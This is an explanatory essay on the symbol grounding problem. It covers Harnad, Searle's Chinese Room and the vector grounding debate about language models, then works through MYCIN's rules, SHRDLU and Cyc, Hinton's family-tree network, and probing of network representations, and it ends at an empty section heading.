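# Symbol grounding and whether learned representations have meaning of their own

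## What is the symbol grounding problem?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who write its programs and read its output. A payroll program, for example, holds strings of characters that its programmers read as names and salaries. It sorts and adds those strings correctly, but nothing in the program connects them to workers or money. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem and gave its standard statement in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). He asked how the interpretation of a system's symbols could belong to the system, when it seems to be parasitic on the meanings in our heads.

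The question arose in cognitive science, where the prevailing view for several decades before Harnad wrote was that the mind is a symbol system and that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. The best evidence for this view came from artificial intelligence, where programs that only manipulated symbols could produce complicated and apparently intelligent behaviour. But if the symbols in those programs mean something only to us, while our own thoughts mean something without anyone interpreting them, the theory has left out a basic property of thought. The same worry has returned with large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of text and, in the simplest case, nothing else.

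### Symbol systems and two kinds of meaning

Harnad defines "symbol system" strictly, by eight conditions. The system consists of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer. Their shapes are arbitrary, just as the word "horse" does not look like a horse. Explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, determine what happens to the tokens. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, never on what anyone takes them to mean. They combine and recombine tokens, so the system has both simple tokens and strings of them. Someone can also interpret the whole system systematically, for example by taking tokens to stand for objects and strings to describe states of affairs.

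In formal logic, for example, one rule lets a reasoner write "Q" whenever "P" and "if P then Q" are already written down. The reasoner could apply this rule without knowing whether "P" is about rain or debt, and the new lines would still be true whenever the starting lines were.

A thermostat does not qualify. It switches the furnace on below 70 degrees, so we can describe it as following a rule, but the rule is nowhere in the thermostat as a string with parts that could turn up again in other rules. Harnad takes from Wittgenstein the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. He insists on all eight conditions, because without them "symbolic" becomes a loose metaphor that fits almost anything. (He does record a colleague's worry that the demand for explicit rules is too strong and would shut out some Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical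 theory.)

The condition about interpretation causes the trouble because it requires only that a symbol system be readable as meaningful, which is a weaker property than having a meaning. Harnad compares such a system to a book, whose marks mean something only because writers and readers have meanings in their heads. This is derived meaning, which a sign has only because someone interprets it. Thoughts seem to have intrinsic meaning, which a system's states have independently of any outside interpreter. Someone who thinks that it is raining does not need a second person to read the thought for it to be about rain.

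The word "intrinsic" can mislead, because it suggests a meaning contained entirely inside the head. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière count a state as intrinsically meaningful as long as no interpreter supplies its meaning. The meaning can still depend entirely on the state's relations with things outside the system, as a thought about Paris may owe its meaning to Paris. Their usage differs from Harnad's book example. They count the sentences a person utters as intrinsically meaningful, because the speaker's own states mean something, and they keep the other category for cases such as words that ants happen to trace in sand. The two usages agree about the states inside a system, which are the subject of the dispute about machines.

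### The Chinese Room

Ten years before Harnad's paper, the philosopher John Searle raised the same worry with a thought experiment, and Harnad presents his own problem as a version of Searle's. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) examined programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no, although the story does not say so, because its programmers had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle accepted these programs as tools for studying the mind, but he rejected the claim, which he called strong AI, that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories.

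Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters between batches and choosing which characters to hand back. He identifies the characters by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, the rules a program, and what he hands back answers. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. When the same people give him stories in English, he answers equally well, and he does understand those stories.

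The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning into two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The story of the room is meant to support premise 2. In the same paper, Searle also claims that brains produce understanding through their particular causal powers. The story doesn't support this claim, which Searle says he assumes as an empirical fact. He accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines that do.

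Most critics have attacked the step from what Searle understands to what the system understands. According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rule book, scratch paper and stores of characters. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and characters, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system but still not know which characters stand for hamburgers, so he concludes that the system would not know either. Some defenders respond that a subsystem inside the man understands Chinese, even if he does not. Searle replies that this subsystem is nothing like the one for English, through which he knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. The Chinese subsystem has only rules for which squiggle follows another.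 He adds that the only reason to credit it with understanding is that it passes as a Chinese speaker, which assumes the point in dispute, that passing is enough for understanding.

This answer assumes that a person understands whatever a part of them understands, which Searle does not establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jack Copeland: parts of the brain solve tensor equations so that people can catch cricket balls, although few of those people could solve one. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the program to someone with multiple personalities. Cole suggests asking the room how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The replies in Chinese would not be Searle's, and they would reflect none of his memories or opinions. These objections weaken the inference from "Searle does not understand"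 to "nothing here understands", but they give little independent reason to think that something there does understand, which was Searle's original complaint.

Harnad sides with Searle against the systems reply, but the grounding problem does not depend on Searle's conclusion. It requires only that the person in the room manipulates the characters by their shape and that the people outside are the ones who interpret them as being about restaurants. A critic who believes a second mind arises in the room still has to explain what makes that mind's characters about hamburgers.

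### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad's own example replaces the room with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. In one of its two versions, you have to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone. You look up the word for zebra and find the characters for "horse" and "striped". You look those up and find more characters, and you continue on what Harnad calls a merry-go-round, never reaching anything but characters.

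Harnad calls this task difficult but doesn't call it hopeless, because cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes from little more. But the cryptologists already had a language and experience of the world. They knew what people tend to write about and what an enemy government was likely to be discussing, and they could combine that knowledge with statistics on how often each word occurs. They worked out what the unknown signs meant by relating them to signs and experiences that already meant something to them.

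In the other version, you have to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your first language, with no earlier language to translate into and no experience to match the entries against. Every definition leads to more symbols, and since none of them means anything to you at the start, no number of lookups will change that. Harnad thinks this task is impossible and that it is the fair comparison for a purely symbolic model of the mind. In a 1990 footnote, he says it would be just as impossible if the learner also had the entire body of Chinese literature, all its computer programs, and anything else that people can put into symbols. That list is now a fair description of the material a language model learns from.

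The example relies on intuition, and philosophers who hold that a word's meaning lies in its role among other words do not accept that a learner confined to words must be without meaning. Defenders of the symbolic theory replied instead that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad did not consider this an answer, because working out how a system tells horses from everything else is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and attaching a camera at the end does not solve it. He proposed building symbols up from learned sensory categories.

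He also limited the scope of the problem, though later discussions often leave this out. He wrote that, strictly speaking, it concerns models of the mind and not artificial intelligence in general. If we only want an automated dictionary, its symbols do not need intrinsic meaning. But he suspected that grounded symbols might make machines perform better, especially in robotics and vision.

### Neural networks and the problem restated for vectors

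Harnad's argument concerns symbol systems, and most present-day AI does not obviously fit his definition. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that a neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so inputs x₁ to xₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ produce the output f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). The outputs of a layer's units, listed in order, form that layer's activation vector for a given input to the network. Nobody writes rules about horses or restaurants into such a network. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers and a measure of error, and training then changes the weights in small steps, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce the error.

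A language model's training examples are pieces of text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector. In the transformer, the dominant design, an operation called attention mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each token's vector, layer after layer, so the vector for "it" can depend on the noun that "it" replaces. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the probability of the token that actually came next is raised. To turn the model into a chatbot, engineers train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, a stage called fine-tuning.

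In a table of the strengths and weaknesses of the two approaches, Harnad wrote that a network avoids the symbol grounding problem as long as it "does not aspire to be a symbol system". His reason was that the patterns inside a network did not break down into parts that recombine under a syntax, so they had no systematic interpretation whose source needed explaining. A network that responds "horse" to pictures of horses connects a name with the right animals, but Harnad denied that its response means "this is a horse". The network could not use "this", "is" and "horse" in other sentences, and he called what it had learned "an inert taxonomy".

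Language models can use words in any sentence, so Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the problem for them as the "vector grounding problem". Harnad had asked about symbols that rules manipulate according to their shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how vectors, which a network transforms by algebra according to their numerical values alone, could refer to things in the world without relying on the interpretations of outsiders. They concede that a model's vectors, unlike the older symbols, are not arbitrary, because training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. But this captures patterns in language without yet connecting the vectors to the things language is about. They also observe that the problem is pressing only for systems that produce something new, as language models do when they write sentences that no one has written before. A photocopier raises no puzzle about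 meaning, because a person meant whatever is on the page.

Harnad (2023) replied in *Vector Grounding?* that moving from symbols to vectors does not help, because vector algebra is mathematics and so still manipulates arbitrary symbols. This is in tension with his 1990 paper, which warned against confusing what a network does with the symbols a computer may use to simulate it. He also objects that a model trained only on words can relate them only to other words, as a dictionary does. This second objection does not depend on whether vector algebra counts as symbol manipulation.

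### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which Coelho Mollo and Millière say is used for five different relations. Suppose a system has an internal representation for the word "dog".

- Referential grounding connects the representation to dogs, the animals in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding links it to the system's own representations in perception and action, such as a visual image of a dog.
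- Relational grounding links it to the system's representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing by "dog".
- Epistemic grounding links it to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Linking a word to an image, to other words, to another speaker's words or to a database connects one representation to another, but does not explain how any of them comes to be about dogs. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist only in the inferences they permit. Their opponents tend to accept this part of the paper. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but denies that anyone has solved the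 vector grounding problem. Harnad agrees that the problem concerns words and their referents, but he would not accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's description of sensorimotor grounding. For him it is the capacity to recognise and handle actual apples, not just to link the word to an image of one, so the solution they reject is narrower than the one he proposed. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that training language models can bring about referential grounding without senses or a body.

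### Content, understanding and consciousness

Writers on symbol grounding discuss three questions and often shift between them. The first is whether a state inside the system has content, meaning that it is about something and can be right or wrong about it. The second is whether the system understands, and the third is whether it is conscious.

Whether a state has content is a separate question from whether anything understands that content, as an example from Coelho Mollo and Millière shows. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to edges, and many philosophers of cognitive science say that the cells represent edges. The cells can also misrepresent. In Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see contours that are not there, they respond even though the page has no edge there. So these states have content, but no one supposes that a few cells in the visual cortex understand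 what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that some language models have states with this kind of content. They expressly do not claim that the models understand language, and they doubt that grounded states would be enough for understanding.

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but thirty years later he described it as having shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or for intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this shift. Someone who does not share Searle's view of how consciousness and intentionality are connected could hold that a program might understand Chinese without being conscious, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding a word. Harnad made a similar distinction in 1990, when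 he wrote that even a system that met all his requirements for intrinsic meaning would not be guaranteed to have subjective meaning. By 2023 he said that he did not really know what "intrinsic meaning" meant, and preferred to ask what it would take for words to mean something *to* a language model. That could mean that the model uses a state as a sign of something, or that it has a felt grasp of what the words are about.

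The separation is disputed, since some people think that nothing is about anything unless someone is aware of it. When Coelho Mollo and Millière presented the published version of their paper on a philosophy blog in 2026, a reader objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. The objection is hard to fault as a point about understanding, but their claim was only about content. It would count against that claim only if content required understanding, which the thermometer example does not show.

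## Where did the meaning in an expert system come from?

Expert systems fit Harnad's definition of a symbol system about as well as any programs do, and some of their builders kept careful records of what they put in and what they left out. An expert system gives advice in a narrow field, such as medicine or, in the case of the commercial system XCON, computer configuration, by applying rules that people have written. Industry took up such programs in the early 1980s. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from a book on one of the earliest expert systems, defines "knowledge engineering" as the process of mapping an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. The phrase suggests that what the expert knows ends up inside the machine, but the rules themselves show that the matter is more complicated.

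### How a rule fires

An expert system has three parts. A rule base holds general if-then rules, a store holds the facts of the current case, and an inference engine compares the two and adds whatever conclusions the rules allow. In MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and blood infections, the rules contained all the medical knowledge. Developers later built SACON, an adviser for engineers, by giving the same engine rules about structural analysis.

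The computer scientist William Clancey studied MYCIN's rules closely because he wanted to use them to teach medical students. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, returns several times to Rule 543, which has four conditions:

1. The patient needs treatment for meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about the organism responsible.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
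4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system.

When all four hold, the engine records evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN reached such rules by working backwards. When a physician consults it about a patient with bacterial meningitis, the engine starts from the goal of finding the organism and tries every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal. At Rule 543, it finds the first three conditions among the stored facts but not the fourth, so it makes establishing whether the patient has received corticosteroids a new goal and searches for rules that could settle it. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, this search led back through two more rules to an on-screen question about whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The physician typed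 NO. The engine then concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed and therefore had not received corticosteroids, so Rule 543 did not fire. If the patient had been on corticosteroids, the rule would have fired and the engine would have added the organisms to the facts of the case.

The 0.4 beside *E. coli* is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System* describes as a number from −1 to +1 that modifies the strength of an inference. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed the method for MYCIN in the mid-1970s, and it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model*. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y(1 − x). Another MYCIN rule gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.2 when an adult patient with bacterial meningitis is an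 alcoholic. If the patient is also taking corticosteroids, both rules apply and the combined factor is 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52.

The arithmetic is clear, but what the number measures is less clear. Clancey found that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed how probable a cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing a treatment. A physician worried about missing a dangerous organism could therefore have given it a higher number than its frequency justified. The rule does not record which judgement lies behind its number, and the engine combines the numbers in the same way regardless.

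A physician who wanted to know the purpose of a question could type WHY, and MYCIN would print the rule that had led to it. The physician in Clancey's excerpt did this three times before answering, and each time got the next rule in the chain. The printed rules were in English, which the program produced from expressions in the programming language LISP. But no number of WHYs would have produced a reason to believe Rule 543, because the program did not contain one. (The reason is that corticosteroids impair the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.)

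### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's favourite example is a shorter MYCIN rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled puzzling over this rule in 1975, soon after joining the project. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. He wondered how MYCIN could understand the rule, and how anyone could say it was reasoning if it didn't.

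Physicians avoid giving tetracycline to children because it binds to growing bone and teeth, a process called chelation. The child's permanent teeth then come through discoloured, and people do not want blackened teeth. MYCIN's rule linked a young patient directly to avoiding the drug. The rule base did not include the chemistry or the social judgement about teeth.

Clancey did not think it was careless to leave the intermediate steps out of the rule. They are the same for nearly every child, so there is usually no point in going through them, and physicians do not do so either. The omission matters when a case is unusual. If a child has an infection that may be fatal, a physician may prescribe tetracycline anyway, because death is worse than discoloured teeth. The physician can break the rule because they know what it is for. MYCIN had no such basis for making an exception. Its developers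 could have added one for fatal infections, but only if they had anticipated the need for it.

In his second example, the missing knowledge was about geography. Meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that people normally encountered by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley, appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area because unusual winds had carried the organisms there. A human expert could work this out, since the disease mechanism was the same and only the organism's route to the patient had changed. MYCIN's rules did not cover the new cases.

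MYCIN could also go wrong within its own specialty of killing bacteria. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before the course ended. The advice was safe only because it went to a doctor, who would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's rules did not cover what the doctor would do with the advice. *Common Sense Knowledge*, an essay on what expert systems lack, points out that full planning would require this information, because MYCIN's actions consist of advice to a doctor.

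Some of the missing meaning lay outside the experts' heads, because a rule's justification could be in the research literature or in a profession's habits without being fully known to the person who supplied the rule. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, very often they could not, or they explained them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had taken. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of "bacteria eating glucose". Biologists had since discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember a useful rule.

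Clancey first labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but in his 1993 retrospective he preferred "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The new label accurately describes derived meaning, because the printout is about infections as a result of what certain people knew and how others read it.

### Renaming the symbols

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had already proposed a way to check how much of a program's apparent understanding came from its readers. His paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". He says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and may mislead himself most of all. The researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can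 convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021) quotes this passage at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

He applied the same test to stored facts. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, reproduces his example of a program that represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If the second symbol is renamed G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive, although the computer has the same information as before.

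We can do the same to Rule 543. With arbitrary labels, it becomes "if G1 is G2, G3 holds, G4 is G5 and G6 holds, then record evidence that G7 is G8 (0.4), G9 (0.2) or G10." If we make the same replacements throughout the program, the engine will carry out every step as before and still reach a combined factor of 0.52 for G8 when the alcoholism rule also fires. But the physician can no longer use the program, because nobody can answer whether the patient is G6 without knowing what G6 stands for.

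Only a pattern of dependence among the symbols remains. G6 is stronger evidence for G8 than for G9, and the inference engine concludes that G6 is false when certain other symbols are false. A specialist in infectious diseases might be able to guess from a large enough pattern that G8 is *E. coli*, much as Harnad's cryptologists deciphered codes. But a small set of renamed rules could equally well describe faults in a car engine.

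MYCIN also encoded fewer relations between its symbols than their English names suggested. Clancey reports that the knowledge base did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The program used white blood cell counts, which are one component of a complete blood count, but its rule language could not express that relation. One rule treated a white cell count below 2.5 units as evidence for certain bacteria. A physician would recognise this as leukopenia, a shortage of white cells that weakens the immune system, but MYCIN had no symbol for that condition. Readers filled in these relations without noticing, because the words brought them to mind.

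The meaning could even change while the symbol stayed the same. In MYCIN, "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture, because rule authors kept using it for whatever they wanted to influence. Clancey called this "concept broadening". It did not hurt performance, but it made the rules harder to understand and modify. We would expect such a change if the symbol's meaning depended on how rule authors used it.

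McDermott's test cannot establish that a program lacks meaning, since neurons have no English labels either and people can still think. The test shows that English labels are a bad reason for crediting a program with understanding, but it doesn't settle whether the structure that remains without them could be a better one.

### A tiny world and an enormous rule book

A designer can deal with the knowledge missing from a program by choosing a world so small that they can write down everything relevant. Terry Winograd did this at MIT with SHRDLU, a program that discussed toy blocks with a person typing at a terminal. It could move the blocks, answer questions about them and use simple facts that the person told it. Winograd (1973) explains that he limited the subject matter so that he could study how language works in a setting with physical objects, events and a continuing conversation. The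 world was a simulation shown on a television screen, and he did not write the program for use with a real robot.

SHRDLU's symbols were connected to more than MYCIN's were. The program could locate and move the things it called blocks, and its answers depended on where those simulated blocks were. These connections would remain if we renamed every symbol. But the blocks were data structures that Winograd had written, with only the properties he had given them. A real block can be chipped or sticky, or can turn out to be a painted sponge. SHRDLU could encounter such things only if somebody first added them to the simulation. The program therefore succeeded in connecting words to a world, but one that its designer had already divided into symbols.

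Douglas Lenat took the opposite course. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked, including facts usually too obvious to state, such as that people stop buying things after they die. By the time Lenat died in 2023, his teams had entered tens of millions of statements. He had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It did not reach that point, although the company that grew out of the project found customers for more specific applications. Cyc's history is good evidence that common sense takes a great deal of work to write down. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because a project could fail to finish its list even if every entry meant something to the machine.

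Expert systems were expensive partly because experts had difficulty turning their knowledge into rules. Mitchell attributes the systems' brittleness, their tendency to fail in new situations, to rule writers' reliance on subconscious knowledge that never gets into the program. For example, MYCIN's rule for protein in the spinal fluid is a table of five ranges of protein levels, each with certainty factors for and against bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Clancey later obtained from the expert two ideas that made the table intelligible but were missing from the program. The first was that a value below 40 suggests a viral infection and a value above 100 suggests one of the others. The second, which the expert gave when pressed further, was that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production.

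When Clancey's group reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to find out what the rules were for. Clancey came to doubt that "transfer" was the right word for knowledge engineers' work. The computer scientists had invented concepts and causal models as they worked, and in the 1993 paper he mocked the old picture of engineers as priests who receive the word from experts, add nothing to it and pass it down to ordinary people. So a rule's meaning could come from both the engineer and the physician, and neither person's contribution was labelled.

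### The frame problem

Harnad thought failures like these had a common cause. In a footnote to his 1990 paper, he describes a program that discusses a scene sensibly and answers questions about who did what and why, but turns out not to "know" that a phone still exists after someone hangs it up and leaves the room. He argues that people may have gaps in their knowledge, but not gaps of this sort, and that such an error casts doubt on whether the program ever had anything like knowledge.

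Researchers knew a version of this difficulty as the frame problem. Originally, this was the problem of how to state formally what an action changes and what it leaves alone. If I pick up a cup, its location changes, but its colour and the location of the table do not. A person does not have to consider these facts one by one, but a program that reasons from explicit statements needs a general way to infer that nearly everything has stayed the same, while still allowing for exceptions, such as a saucer that moves because it is stuck to the cup.

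Harnad thought researchers had misdiagnosed the problem, which he traced to programmers having to guess in advance every contingency that might matter. As long as the symbols are ungrounded, he argued, there is probably no practical limit to them. Adding another rule only adds more ungrounded symbols, like another turn around the Chinese dictionary. Programmers overlook this because their own grounded understanding makes the program's output look meaningful. He called this effect a "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", in which we see our own interpretations reflected back at us.

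The tetracycline rule fits this account, but it also fits Clancey's less radical one. He thought that MYCIN lacked causal knowledge and explicit strategies, and he tried to supply them with more symbols. His analysis suggests why adding symbols has no natural stopping point. Explaining tetracycline's effect on teeth soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, so someone has to choose how far to go. But an expert also has to stop somewhere, and usually stops at a level that is familiar and useful. The expert might differ from MYCIN in having experience of bodies and teeth, as Harnad would say, or simply in having much more knowledge and a better way of finding the relevant part of it.

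Brittleness alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks also make unpredictable errors in unfamiliar situations, and that changes to an input too small for people to notice can cause mistakes. Some of these networks classify photographs, so they have at least part of the sensory connection that Harnad found missing from symbol systems. If they are brittle too, lack of grounding cannot be the whole explanation for brittleness, though it may still explain the particular ways expert systems failed.

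### What could be said for the symbols

Some defenders, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, appealed to a connection with the world "in the right way". Harnad fairly complained that this leaves the hard part unexplained, but the idea does make a difference to MYCIN.

In an ordinary consultation, the physician connected the program's symbols to the patient. The symbol for white cell count changed when somebody read a laboratory report and typed a number. Suppose instead that a blood analyser sent the count straight to the program, and that the program's conclusions controlled a pump that delivered antibiotics. Nobody would need to read the symbols. We could rename all of them, and the one once called "white blood count" would still rise and fall with the white cells in the patient's blood and affect the patient's treatment. This looks much more like meaning that belongs to the system.

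Connecting a symbol to an instrument still doesn't fully explain its meaning. If an engineer plugged in the wrong cable, the blood count symbol would follow the patient's temperature instead. We would call this a mistake because we know what the symbol was supposed to track, but it is not obvious what in the program would make this a mistake. Few of MYCIN's other symbols are as easy to connect as a blood count. No instrument detects whether a patient is an alcoholic or a compromised host, and building one would require solving much of the problem that Harnad said Fodor's answer had skipped.

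Another defence relies on the inferential links between symbols, which survived the renaming test. On inferential-role theories, a symbol gets its meaning at least partly from the inferences that lead to it and follow from it. Johnston and Williams (2009) make points on both sides in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*. They observe that "nuclear_weapon" is as arbitrary as "waffle_blah" to a purely symbolic program. But they also point out that a program can use one symbol for a concept in one kind of proof and for its negation in another, so only the symbol's use in reasoning, not its name, reveals what it means.

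By that standard, MYCIN's symbol for corticosteroids had some meaning. It had different causes and consequences from the symbol for alcoholism, and the engine treated the two differently whether or not anyone read their names. But the symbols had little meaning because they took part in few inferences. A symbol for *E. coli* with no connection to being alive, or even to being a bacterium, has only a small part of the role that the concept of *E. coli* has in a physician's thinking. A defender of Cyc could reasonably say that adding inferences would give the symbols more meaning. Harnad would answer that no number of inferences connects a symbol to bacteria in particular.

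People wrote the rules, but that does not settle this dispute. A medical student also learns the tetracycline rule from other people, often by memorising it without an explanation, and we do not say that the student's belief is only the lecturer's. But the student has seen children's teeth, can find out why the drug harms them, and may one day have a patient for whom the rule is wrong.

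## What do learning systems build that nobody wrote in?

A few years after Clancey analyzed MYCIN's rules, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on facts about two families. An expert system could have stored the same facts as a list. Hinton didn't specify which properties of the people mattered, but some of the network's units came to track properties that none of the facts mentioned. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes the result, which is still one of the easiest examples to follow because the network is small enough to inspect unit by unit.

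### Two family trees

The two family trees, one English and one Italian, have twelve members each and the same shape, so everyone has a counterpart in the other family. There are twelve relationships, including father and niece. Each fact consists of a person, a relationship, and everyone who has that relationship to the person. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. The trees contain 104 such facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them.

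The network had 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the unit for Colin and the unit for "aunt". Activity then passed through a layer with six units for the person and six for the relationship, a layer of twelve units, a layer of six, and 24 output units, one per person. Any two people were equally similar at the input, because each was represented by a different unit. Hinton had in effect done McDermott's renaming before training began, since labeling Colin's unit G1073 would have changed nothing. But the six units for the person were too few to give each of the 24 people a separate unit, so the network had to represent people by patterns of activity across the six.

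*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) sets out the training method. Each unit applies the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to its weighted sum x, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. The error over all the examples is E = ½ΣΣ(y − d)², where y is the actual activity of an output unit and d is the desired activity. This formula has no term for generation or nationality. Starting from the output units and working backwards, the method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect E, and so which way to adjust that weight. Hinton trained the network with 1,500 passes through the 100 examples.

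After training, one of the six units for people mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode that difference, so Colin and his Italian counterpart Alfonso produced very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. Another unit encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the six encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that each of the twelve relationships already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. One of the units for relationships did specialise in the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that including a relationship like "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the sex of the person in the question too.

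These distinctions allow what Hinton calls micro-inferences. A unit in the middle of the network might combine "youngest generation" with "aunt" to favour everyone in the middle generation, and the same unit would help with many facts. Inferences like this let the network answer questions it had not seen. Hinton trained it twice from different random starting weights and tested it on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Four questions are very few, but a system that only associates names would find them hard, because the person in each question had never appeared with the correct answer during training.

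Hinton suggested describing a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, rather than by saying it means that someone is old. This avoids what he called awkward questions about whether the network really understands what "old" means. A unit then represents a way of dividing people into two groups, and in a good set of units, these divisions make the regularities easy to express.

His caution was justified, since we supply the labels here too. The network has a unit that separates the two trees, but nothing connects the English tree to England. The trees have the same shape, so if we swapped all the English and Italian names, the facts would be just as consistent and the unit would work just as well. People also chose the facts, the twelve relationships and the number of units, but training produced the groupings, which people had chosen themselves in MYCIN.

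### Reading a network and changing it

Modern networks have activation vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a distinction is usually spread across many of them. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier, to predict a chosen property from these vectors. For example, to find out whether a network's vectors differ between sentences with singular and plural subjects, they run many sentences through it, save the vectors and label each one "singular" or "plural". They train the probe to predict the labels, without changing the network, and then test the probe on new sentences.

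The simplest probe is linear. It gives each possible label a score by multiplying the numbers in the vector by fixed weights and adding the results. It succeeds only if the property corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units and can find more complicated patterns, but it may compute the property itself from information that the network only passed along. As a check, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, training the network has added little.

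Even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses the property the probe detects. A mechanic can tell from the heat of a car's bonnet how hard the engine has been working, but the engine does not use the bonnet's temperature. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers intervene by changing the activation vector so that the property appears different. They then let the network continue and check whether its output changes as expected.

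*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates the difference with a pattern that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The pattern became active in response to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A pattern for bridges or famous landmarks in general would have done the same, so the researchers checked that only this bridge produced the strongest activity. They then increased the pattern's activity. When asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the altered model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

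### A board recovered from lists of moves

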